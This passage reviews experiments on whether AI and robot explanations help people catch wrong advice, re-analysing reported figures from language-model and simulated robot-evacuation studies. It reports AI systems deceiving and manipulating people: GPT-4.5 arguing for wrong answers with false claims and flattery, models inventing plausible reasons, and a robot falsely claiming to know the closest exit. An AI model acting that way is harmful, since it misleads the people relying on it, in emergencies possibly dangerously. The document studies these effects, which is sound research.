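Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the explanations in these experiments gave people little help in catching mistakes. Judging a beer review is so easy that people don't need help with it, and following an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering it. The explanation saves little work in either case, so people may as well accept the AI's answer.

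Vasconcelos and colleagues put the trade-off in words. In symbols, it is roughly that checking pays when

*q* × *v* × *s* > *c*

Here *q* is how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is wrong, *v* is the chance that a check would expose the mistake, *s* is the loss she would avoid by catching it, and *c* is the time and effort checking takes. An explanation that points to something easy to inspect lowers *c* and raises *v*, so she checks more, while one that only makes the system sound competent lowers *q*, so she checks less.

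Researchers tested the idea with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was usually right suggested one of them. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it clearly reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that size is tedious, but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is fairly quick.

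When the researchers described the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), the benefit disappeared, and people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. By contrast, when the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. The result for written routes is evidence against the form account, which predicts that they would make people accept wrong suggestions more often, although a list of turns isn't much like a persuasive sentence.

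People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always catches the mistake is worth at most 10 cents per answer at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

The much higher stakes of a fire may not protect people from accepting wrong advice. Participants in the simulated drone missions took the stakes seriously, but they often gave way to the robot's advice, which they had no means of checking. Raising the stakes, *s*, does little when *v* is close to zero. An alarm also raises *c* by putting people under time pressure, which the maze experiments did not do.

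The maze task also favored explanations because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, so participants could always see the evidence of a mistake on the screen. If a language model invents smoke in the east stairwell, its listener has no such evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results by calling the system "the AI", giving it no personality, and reminding participants that they could reject its suggestions. A robot that talks and points differs from this setup, and its manner would affect *q* in the inequality.

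### Something to check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They model this on mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to confirm. For example, finding a way through a large maze can take a long time, but checking a proposed path only requires following it.

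To support this, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the answer, and by whether people and AI together did better than either alone. A person who always follows the AI can't do better than it does, so doing better together requires some ability to tell right advice from wrong. People and AI did better together in all five results with verifiable explanations. They didn't in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did as well when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, and five successes is a small number.

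They call the dangerous case "plausible but wrong", meaning that an AI makes a bad decision for a credible reason. The sentence about smoke in the east stairwell is an example.

On this view, whether the explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. Suppose the robot's planner chose the west stairs because of an old map, and the language model generates the explanation "You can see through the glass that the west stairs are clear." That isn't why the planner chose them, but the explanation still helps the employee if she looks and sees smoke. A faithful explanation such as "My map shows the east stairs as closed" doesn't point her to anything she can check by looking.

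Checking an explanation can also expose an error without revealing the right answer. If a maze route crosses a wall, that route is bad, but another may exist. Similarly, an employee who catches the robot in a false statement about a warning light learns that it is unreliable, but she still has to work out which stairs to take. She also has to know what to look for to catch the error. Fok and Weld draw on research on group problem-solving, which found that a person with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise it and there is time to demonstrate it. People in an evacuation have little time and often lack the necessary knowledge.

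### False reasons for correct advice

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the explanations while keeping the AI's advice always correct. In it, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. A control group worked without advice. The others received the advice by itself, with a correct explanation or with an incorrect one. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote both kinds of explanation. The incorrect ones attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

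People working alone were right 60.8 percent of the time. They were right 87.9 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, 92.5 percent when it came with a correct explanation, and 86.0 percent when it came with an incorrect one. The advice was never wrong, so these last three figures are essentially values of R, and the experiment did not measure W. Correct explanations led to significantly better results than incorrect ones, but incorrect explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation. The two kinds of explanation were both well written and similar in length, so their effects differed because of what they said, which the form account does not predict. Participants could open a description of the three styles at any time, so they could check the explanations against it.

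After the AI was gone, Spitzer and colleagues asked participants to describe each style in their own words and scored the answers for accuracy. The result was more troubling: people who had followed good advice but read incorrect explanations for it scored 54.6 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for those who had seen only the AI's answers. Similarly, if a robot correctly sends an employee west but falsely says there is smoke in the east stairwell, the employee might repeat the claim to colleagues or steer firefighters away from a usable staircase.

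Researchers have given much less attention to wrong instructions that come with false reasons. When Spitzer and colleagues sorted earlier research by whether the advice and the explanation were correct, they listed only four studies in which both were wrong. One of them, a 2024 experiment on identifying birds, found that incorrect explanations could deceive people who knew nothing about the subject, and most people know about as little about what is happening behind a closed stairwell door.

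## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model can produce on request the kind of argument for a wrong answer that Bansal and colleagues had to write by hand. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why an answer to a question was correct, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. Both times it wrote a tidy paragraph of the same form. A robot's software could likewise get an explanation for taking the west stairs or the east stairs, regardless of which was correct.

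Kim and colleagues note that language models also rarely give an answer without explaining it, even when no one asks for an explanation, and suggest that training is the reason. Developers commonly tune a model on people's preferences between alternative replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. This rewards replies for satisfying the reader, even if they are false. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that a model's made-up answers often match its correct ones in tone and fluency, so a listener can't tell them apart by how they sound.

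How helpful an explanation seems is a poor guide to whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues showed people DeepSeek R1's answers to science problems. R1 writes a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Some participants read the trace, and others read an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards. People said the later explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace. Traces aren't always faithful either, but the model that wrote the later explanations had not produced the answers.

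Models can also sound more certain than they should. According to Palod and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models often overstate their confidence, particularly on tasks that need specialist knowledge, and Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. An employee who asks a robot whether the east stairwell is clear may therefore get a confident answer that has no basis. Even a model that usually expresses uncertainty when it lacks information might write the sentence about smoke if a route planner supplies the instruction and the developers have told the model to justify it.

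### What a reason does to R and W

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictitious language model. The researchers varied whether the reply was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources, and each person saw all eight combinations once. Participants never learned which replies were right.

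| Theta's reply | R (right answers followed) | W (wrong answers followed) | R − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

In the first row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen misleading questions. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly.

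Without sources, adding an explanation raised W by 4.6 points and R by 11. People followed Theta more often when it was wrong, which fits the worry about fluent explanations, but their discrimination improved. The rise in W could also be chance, since the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 11 if the answers are treated as independent. The evidence that explanations increase agreement in general is better, because the researchers' statistical model showed a clear increase for right answers and no reliable sign of a different increase for wrong ones.

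The explanations had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to question the answer. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6 percent when it explained its wrong answer. People also rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale). Fewer questions could matter in a corridor, where asking "How do you know?" is one of the few checks an employee has time for.

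However, follow-up questions may not help much. In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran beforehand, 16 people used ChatGPT itself and could ask it as many questions as they liked. When its first reply was wrong, their final answer agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases. The researchers then had participants repeat the tasks and encouraged them to challenge ChatGPT's answers or ask for more information, but participants changed their own answers in only 3 of 47 cases.

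Palod and colleagues used problems that people could hardly check. They recruited high-school graduates online and put 25 in each of five groups. Each person saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek R1. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

The paper says that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Its own tables show the opposite:

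| What people saw | R | W | R − W | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Because half of the answers were wrong, the measure works out as

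false trust = W / (R + W)

It can therefore fall while W rises, as long as R rises proportionally more. This happened with the one-sided explanation, which argued only that the answer was correct. It raised W by about 4 points and R by nearly 14. Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was high without an explanation because participants knew too little to judge an answer by itself. That is plausible, but it also means the explanations gave them something useful.

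With 25 people per group, each figure for W comes from only about 100 judgements. The 95 percent interval for the 4-point rise runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of 18, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person judging several answers. Researchers would need at least 670 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise that small. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether a one-sided reason increases overreliance.

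The evidence is clearer that explanations strengthen false beliefs. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the wrong verdict's effect by a little over 40 percent.

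This is close to the comparison a robot study would need, but the participants only moved a slider, and the researchers had selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They suggest that surprising or emotional content may be responsible. Another possibility is that people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to change their beliefs.

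Adding written reasons can also remove the benefit of good advice. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals for a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its written rationale. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the team later concluded that the recommendation alone improved decisions, while adding a rationale made people follow it more without improving their decisions. This was a change from the draft, whose title suggests that rationales helped.

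The extra deference was strongest when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal, even though an expert panel would have advanced some of those proposals. This pattern fits Jakubik and colleagues' finding about forecasts of losses. Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes only 72 as experts. The evidence is also limited because a panel's opinion of a health proposal is a much less certain standard than whether a staircase contains smoke.

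### Talking people out of a right answer

A robot with a language model can also argue back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much that matters. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions. The last was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

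About half of the students discussed each question with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, in a text chat of up to five minutes. The others saw a single message that named an answer as correct and gave no reason. Among students who had known the right answer to the last question, 42 percent gave it up after the chat, compared with 17 percent after the message. Both percentages are values of W. The 25-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

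The students had already seen the adviser at work on the first four questions, where it had been either right every time or wrong every time. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question, and half never did. The table shows how many adopted the wrong answer on the last question:

| | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
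| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students had learned that the adviser was always wrong, most of them stopped listening to it. Without feedback, a bad record did not detectably protect them. The apparent increase in W from 38 to 48 percent could be chance, and the data are also consistent with a bad record reducing W by up to about 10 points. Jones and colleagues' second experiment gave no feedback and ended with a question students were very unsure about. The adviser persuaded 90 percent of students after four right answers and 89 percent after four wrong ones.

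An employee could use a robot for a long time and still know little about how reliable it is in an emergency. She soon finds out whether it was right about a meeting room, but she may not find out whether it was right about the fire exits until there is a fire. Jones and colleagues also found that people mostly trusted the language model from the start and lost trust when they saw it fail, so a newly installed robot might be persuasive without a good record.

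The conversation differed from the hint in more than giving a reason. The researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. It could answer objections, and it sometimes flattered students, with flattery associated with greater success. The students also had no money at stake. The 25-point difference shows how much effect a model told to persuade can have in a conversation. A robot that adds one mistaken sentence to an instruction probably has a smaller effect.

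In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested a more ordinary assistant. They asked 306 people to decide whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. Participants made a decision, saw the advice of an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and then decided again. One group saw only the advice. Depending on their group, the others could also look up explanations on a dashboard of charts, get them from a scripted chatbot or discuss them with an assistant running on GPT-4. All three drew on the same five explanation methods.

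| How people got explanations | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 43% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 89% |

The right-hand column shows W for people who started with the correct answer and then saw wrong advice. W more than doubled with the GPT-4 assistant, while the share who switched to right advice rose much less. Unlike the explanations in the experiments by Kim and by Palod, the GPT-4 assistant's explanations made discrimination between right and wrong advice much worse. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62 percent without explanations and 63 percent with the GPT-4 assistant) because gains on some applicants offset losses on others.

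There are reasons for caution about the 89 percent figure. The AI gave wrong advice on only about three of the ten applicants, so each person had few chances to abandon a right answer. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the rest of the experiment. People in that group spent an average of 62 minutes on the task, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, so some may have been tired by the end. Still, the increase from the dashboard to GPT-4 was statistically significant. The GPT-4 group didn't report more trust in the AI than the dashboard group did, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem.

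### Catching a false reason

Conversation can also help people find the truth. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students got no feedback. When these students disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions, GPT-4.5 persuaded 81 percent of them in conversation if it argued for the right answer and 48 percent if it argued for the wrong one. Bare hints persuaded 25 percent when they were right and 32 percent when they were wrong. Conversation therefore raised R by 56 points and W by 16, which moved discrimination from slightly below zero to 33 points.

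This result is weaker support for robots that explain themselves than it appears, because Jones and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis and the students who heard right answers were in a different group from those who heard wrong ones. In the students' first conversations, the gap was only 65 to 59 percent, which could be chance. Across all four experiments, the language models had some advantage when arguing for the truth, but its size depended on how confident people were in their own answer beforehand. The advantage was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90 percent confident and about 1 point for people who were 50 percent confident.

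This is a problem for the employee in the corridor, because the people most likely to want guidance are those who don't know which stairs are safe, and they have nothing to compare the robot's explanation with. Someone who already knows that the east stairs are safe may notice that the explanation doesn't fit.

Model-written explanations work best when the reader has all the evidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used LSAT questions, which contain all the information needed to answer them. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 percent right, while those who also read a language model's explanation got 72.5 percent right. The AI alone scored 60 percent. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's correct answers and to find the correct answer when the AI was wrong. But Bansal and colleagues had found that written arguments for wrong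 LSAT answers misled people, so having all the evidence doesn't guarantee a good result.

On abstract visual puzzles, by contrast, Cohen, Feng and Bloch report that compared with the AI's answer alone, the explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, and people recovered from the AI's mistakes much less often. Readers can check an argument against an LSAT question line by line because both are text. Comparing a paragraph with a pattern of shapes is harder, just as written maze routes were harder to check than drawn ones in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study. This supports the view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

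People notice some faults in an explanation. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the three questions where they appeared.

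Better models may make such slips less often. When GPT-4.5 had to defend a wrong answer in Jones and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes gave up and admitted that the student was right. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, it gave up in 54 percent of the conversations where it had to argue that the starter would reach half its ten-day size on day 5 rather than day 9. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. This is partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still given up in 4.6 percent of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer. If newer models are better at defending false claims consistently, people lose one of the signs that made them doubt Pepper.

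Sources helped more reliably than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adding links to a bare answer lowered W from 78.2 to 68.2 percent and raised R from 67.2 to 73.4. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so a reader could discover that Theta was wrong, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Those who did click followed wrong answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those who had links but didn't click, although more careful people may have been more likely to click. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer with sources raised W again, to 76.9 percent.

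Palod and colleagues had a language model write one argument for the answer and another against it. People who read both accepted 46.9 percent of wrong answers, the lowest share in any group. Showing both sides makes sense because a reader who sees only one has to come up with the objections herself. Palod and colleagues call this the only format that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone, but in their own figures, summaries of the reasoning trace did both as well. The drop in wrong answers accepted, compared with the answer alone, is also uncertain, with an interval running from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 7.

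### Is fluency the cause?

None of these experiments isolates fluency by comparing a smooth version of a reason with an awkward one. Language models usually add fluency, length, detail and a confident tone at once.

Fluency can't be the whole cause, because people respond to an explanation's content even when the style stays much the same. The same chatbot wrote Theta's consistent and contradictory explanations, yet people followed the contradictory ones less. Danry and colleagues found no measurable difference in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity between their honest and deceptive explanations, but the two still had different effects. People also found deceptive explanations less credible when the stated reason didn't logically support the conclusion.

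The best hint that wording matters comes from a study by He and colleagues. Their dashboard and GPT-4 assistant used the same methods to explain the same AI, but the assistant put the results into conversational prose, and more of its users gave up correct answers. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this, the GPT-4 group identified the factors behind the AI's decisions less accurately than the dashboard group. But the GPT-4 group could also ask questions in their own words, so the wording of the explanations wasn't the only difference.

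Language models have also been more persuasive than human writers when arguing for wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, either GPT-5 or another participant argued for an assigned answer. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 63 percent of people when its answer was wrong, compared with 33 percent for human advisers. For right answers, the figures were 78 and 65 percent. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found language models more persuasive than people with an incentive to persuade, for both true and false answers.

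GPT-5 wrote smoothly, but its messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for people. Some human advisers defended correct answers with obviously false claims, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Much of GPT-5's advantage may come from knowing more about the questions. A language model in a robot would have that advantage when discussing physics but not a stairwell it has no information about.

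Asking a model to be more persuasive doesn't separate the causes either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations written by a language model. The extreme versions also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so they differed from the neutral ones in more than persuasiveness.

Expressed confidence is easier to vary, because software can display the model's confidence in each answer. On the LSAT questions, showing the AI's probabilities alongside its answers lowered agreement with right answers from 62.5 to 55 percent. It also raised the share of people who found the correct answer when the AI was wrong, from 27.5 to 35 percent. People became more cautious, but their total score barely changed. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that showing probabilities led to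 better accuracy and more recovery from mistakes than explanations did. Showing uncertainty can therefore reduce overreliance, but it can sometimes lead people to reject good advice. It also requires a system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, and a robot with an outdated map may have no information indicating that the map is wrong.

All of these explanations were text on a screen. Readers could reread and compare the two population figures, and some could open a link. An employee listening to a robot during an alarm hears the reason once, at the robot's pace, while the robot may already be moving towards the west stairs.

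## What happened when scripted robots gave reasons for their directions?

The language models in those experiments didn't direct anyone around a building. The experiments most similar to the corridor with two stairwells use scripted robots, and most take place on a screen. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) is the closest. In its simulated office, a robot points one way during an emergency while a crowd runs the other way, and the researchers varied the reason the robot gave for following its direction.

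### A robot against a crowd

The participants were Americans paid three dollars through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. After practising with the controls, each followed the robot through a virtual 3D office to a meeting room. On the way, the robot went in a figure eight around some cubicles. In pilot tests, 64 percent of people rated its guidance as bad. In the meeting room, participants answered two short questions, one about how well the robot had guided them. Then an emergency message appeared on the screen and a countdown began. Animated people ran to the left, while the robot stood at the door and pointed to the right.

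Each participant got one of four messages, all beginning "Excuse me, would you like to follow me". One message ended there, and the other three added a reason. Nayyar and colleagues modelled the wording on Langer's copying-machine requests and ordered the messages by how much explanation they contained. They write that the robot displayed the messages, so people probably read them on the screen.

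| Robot's message | Followed the robot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (group from an earlier study) | 7 of 59 | 11.9% |
| Request only | 13 of 59 | 22.0% |
| "...because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 | 25.0% |
| "...because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |
| "...because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 | 44.1% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes. With the last message, 27 people followed the robot, 27 followed the crowd, and the other six ended up in neither corridor.

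### What each reason added

The request on its own is the bare instruction here, so it is the right baseline for judging what a reason adds. The 95 percent interval for a difference between two groups is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p* is the share who followed the robot and *n* is the size of the group.

The placebic reason, "Because I am a robot", did 3 points better than the plain request, with an interval from about −12 to 18. That interval excludes an effect close to the 33-point increase Langer found for small favours, but it includes zero, which is consistent with her finding of no effect for large ones. If the true effect is 3 points, researchers would need about 3,000 people per message to have a good chance of detecting it.

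This placebic reason may also be less neutral than Langer's. A person who has just followed a robot in circles could take "I am a robot" as a reason to go with the humans. A small positive effect of hearing any reason and a small negative effect of being reminded that the guide is a robot could then cancel out.

According to the abstract, explanations make people more likely to follow the robot even when they are uninformative. That claim relies on a comparison with the silent robot in the first row. Compared with silence, the placebic message raised following by 13 points (interval about −1 to 27), but the plain request raised it by 10, so most of the apparent effect of an empty reason could come from the request itself. The silent group also took part in a different study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The paper's conclusion qualifies the abstract's claim by reporting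 that the effect of uninformative explanations was not statistically significant.

Claiming to know the closest exit had a much larger effect, raising following by 22 percentage points over the plain request, with an interval from about 5 to 39. This difference would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the ten possible pairwise comparisons among the five groups. But following rose steadily across the four messages in the order the researchers had given them, and a test for such a trend gives a *p*-value of about 0.007. In a second experiment with new participants, 42.4 percent of those given the closest-exit message followed, almost the same share as before. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

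"Emergency robot" falls in between, 10 points above the plain request, with an interval from about −6 to 25. Nayyar and colleagues included it to remind people that the robot was an authority, but it is unclear from the data whether the reminder worked.

So the content of the reason mattered more than its form. This is not very reassuring, because the content was false. The two exits were equally far from the meeting room, so neither was the closest. Participants could not check the robot's claim because they could not see either exit without going a considerable distance.

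### Why the rates are neither R nor W

Both corridors in this experiment led out of the building and took equally long, so nobody made a mistake by following the robot. The 44.1 percent is a compliance rate, and it can't be split into right instructions followed (R) and wrong ones followed (W).

Suppose the researchers had blocked the robot's exit, out of sight of the meeting room. Participants at the door would have had the same information as before, so about 44 percent would still have set off after the robot when it claimed to know the closest exit, and about 22 percent when it gave no reason. Because these percentages would be the same whether the exit was open or blocked, the claim would raise both R and W by 22 points and leave discrimination (R minus W) at zero. Some people might turn back at the blockage, but they would already have lost time.

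That reasoning applies to any false claim that the robot would make regardless of the facts and that a listener can't check before choosing, such as the sentence about smoke in the east stairwell.

There are reasons to doubt that the 22 points would carry over to a real corridor. In a computer game with a countdown, text on the screen is usually a hint, and players learn to take hints. Participants also lost nothing by picking the wrong side. All four messages were equally stilted ("would you like to follow me because I am a robot?"), so it is unknown whether a language model's more natural wording would have persuaded more people.

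Participants' accounts of their choices were a poor indicator of where they went. Across the conditions, 47.4 percent reported using the robot's guidance once the emergency began, but only about 31 percent of those who got a message ended up in the robot's corridor. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds.

### Making up for a bad record

Nayyar and Wagner tested the silent robot in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, a 2019 study with 480 participants in which the robots gave no messages. The study varied whether the robot had made the figure-eight mistake, whether a crowd ran the other way, and whether one robot led people to the exit or several robots stood at junctions, each pointing to the next.

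| Share who followed silent robots | No crowd, no mistake | No crowd, mistake | Crowd, no mistake | Crowd, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads the way | 75.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 11.9% |
| Robots posted at junctions | 26.7% | 18.6% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

A single robot lost 15 points because of its earlier mistake when there was no crowd, and 33 points when there was one. The difference could be chance, but it makes sense that people abandon a bad guide more readily when they have another one to follow.

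The 45 percent matters more for the question of explanations, because it is the share of people who followed a robot that had made no mistake and gave no message, against the same crowd. In the later experiment, 44 percent followed a robot that had led people in circles and then claimed to know the closest exit. Nobody could check that one-sentence claim, yet people followed this visibly bad guide about as often as the good silent one. The comparison runs across two studies, and part of the recovery probably came from the robot asking people to follow it. But people had good evidence that this robot was unreliable, and after its message that evidence lost most of its effect on their behaviour.

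Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Robots Say No* that a reason can also help restore trust after a robot lets someone down. Thirty-eight people played a computer firefighting game in which they searched a burning building with a robot teammate, which they needed for some of the fires. Halfway through, they called the robot and it refused to come. Half of them got the message "I'm busy," and the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases, it came back after 30 seconds.

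At several points, the game asked players how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10. The refusal hurt about equally with and without the explanation:

| Trust in the robot | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explained refusal | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

By the end, players who had read the explanation trusted the robot almost as much as before, and the gap between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026). The evidence from a longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, is weaker. Trust fell by 6.35 points on a 100-point scale without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues treat only the first drop as significant, but the two are almost the same size. "I'm busy" is also curt, so politeness may account for some of the difference in the in-game ratings.

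The game measured trust, not whether people followed advice. But as in the evacuation, the players could not see the person the robot was helping. The explanation happened to be true, but the robot could have given the same message about an invented evacuee, and trust would presumably have recovered just as much.

Webb and colleagues had the robot explain itself during the refusal partly because of a finding in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015). In that study's simulated office evacuation, a robot that had made a mistake apologised, promised to do better or gave people additional reasons to trust it. More people followed it out of the building when it did this during the emergency than when it did so after the mistake. Nayyar's robot also gave its reason at the moment people had to choose, and a robot that speaks through a language model can do this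 every time.

### A longer explanation

Nayyar and colleagues' second experiment compared the closest-exit message with one about four times as long. In the long version, the robot told people there was an emergency in another part of the building and others were leaving. It also said it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the nearest one that wasn't blocked. This is the scripted message most like what a language model would produce if a developer asked it to justify a route.

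The extra detail didn't raise the share of people who followed the robot's directions, which was 38.6 percent with the long message (22 of 57) and 42.4 percent with the short one (25 of 59). The interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 22 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

People who got the long message took 7.5 seconds longer to get out, and the countdown in the 2019 version of the simulation lasted only 40 seconds. The statistics for that delay contain an error. The paper gives a *t*-value of 2.04 with 29 degrees of freedom and a *p*-value of 0.004, but that *t*-value corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.05. The delay is plausible, and speech would make it longer, because the message's 64 words take about 25 seconds to say at an ordinary pace.

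According to the paper, human emergency staff learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation so that people leave faster and comply more. In the first experiment, where every message was short, adding a reason did not slow people down. The only odd result was that people evacuated more slowly after the plain request than after two of the longer messages, which the researchers attributed to chance.

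### The postponed physical study

The researchers did all of this on a screen and planned to repeat it with real robots. A project poster, *Interactive and Collaborative Robot assisted Emergency Evacuations* (February 2020), gives a mid-March start date and warns that explanations may cause overtrust. The team postponed the experiments because of COVID-19.

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues later staged evacuations in a real building, described in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023). They set off a smoke alarm during what the 112 participants thought was an ordinary experiment with a robot. The robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and 95.28 percent followed it.

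*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one part of the study in detail. A remote-controlled robot led each person to a cubicle to read an article. Four minutes later the alarm went off, and the robot turned to the door and gestured with both arms. Twelve of 14 people followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. Both exits had exit signs, and the robot had made no deliberate mistake beforehand.

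The conditions in these papers cover single people and groups, and one robot that leads versus several that point. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) also lists plans for the robot to change its directions midway, guide people through a closed door or tell them to shelter in place, and for actors to ignore it. None of these conditions compares an instruction that comes with a reason to one that doesn't. The physical study went ahead, but the comparison of explanations still exists only as an online simulation.

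Nayyar and colleagues expected placebic reasons to have more influence under the stress of a real evacuation, but that prediction remains untested. Their online data give little reason to expect it, though the participants were sitting safely at home.

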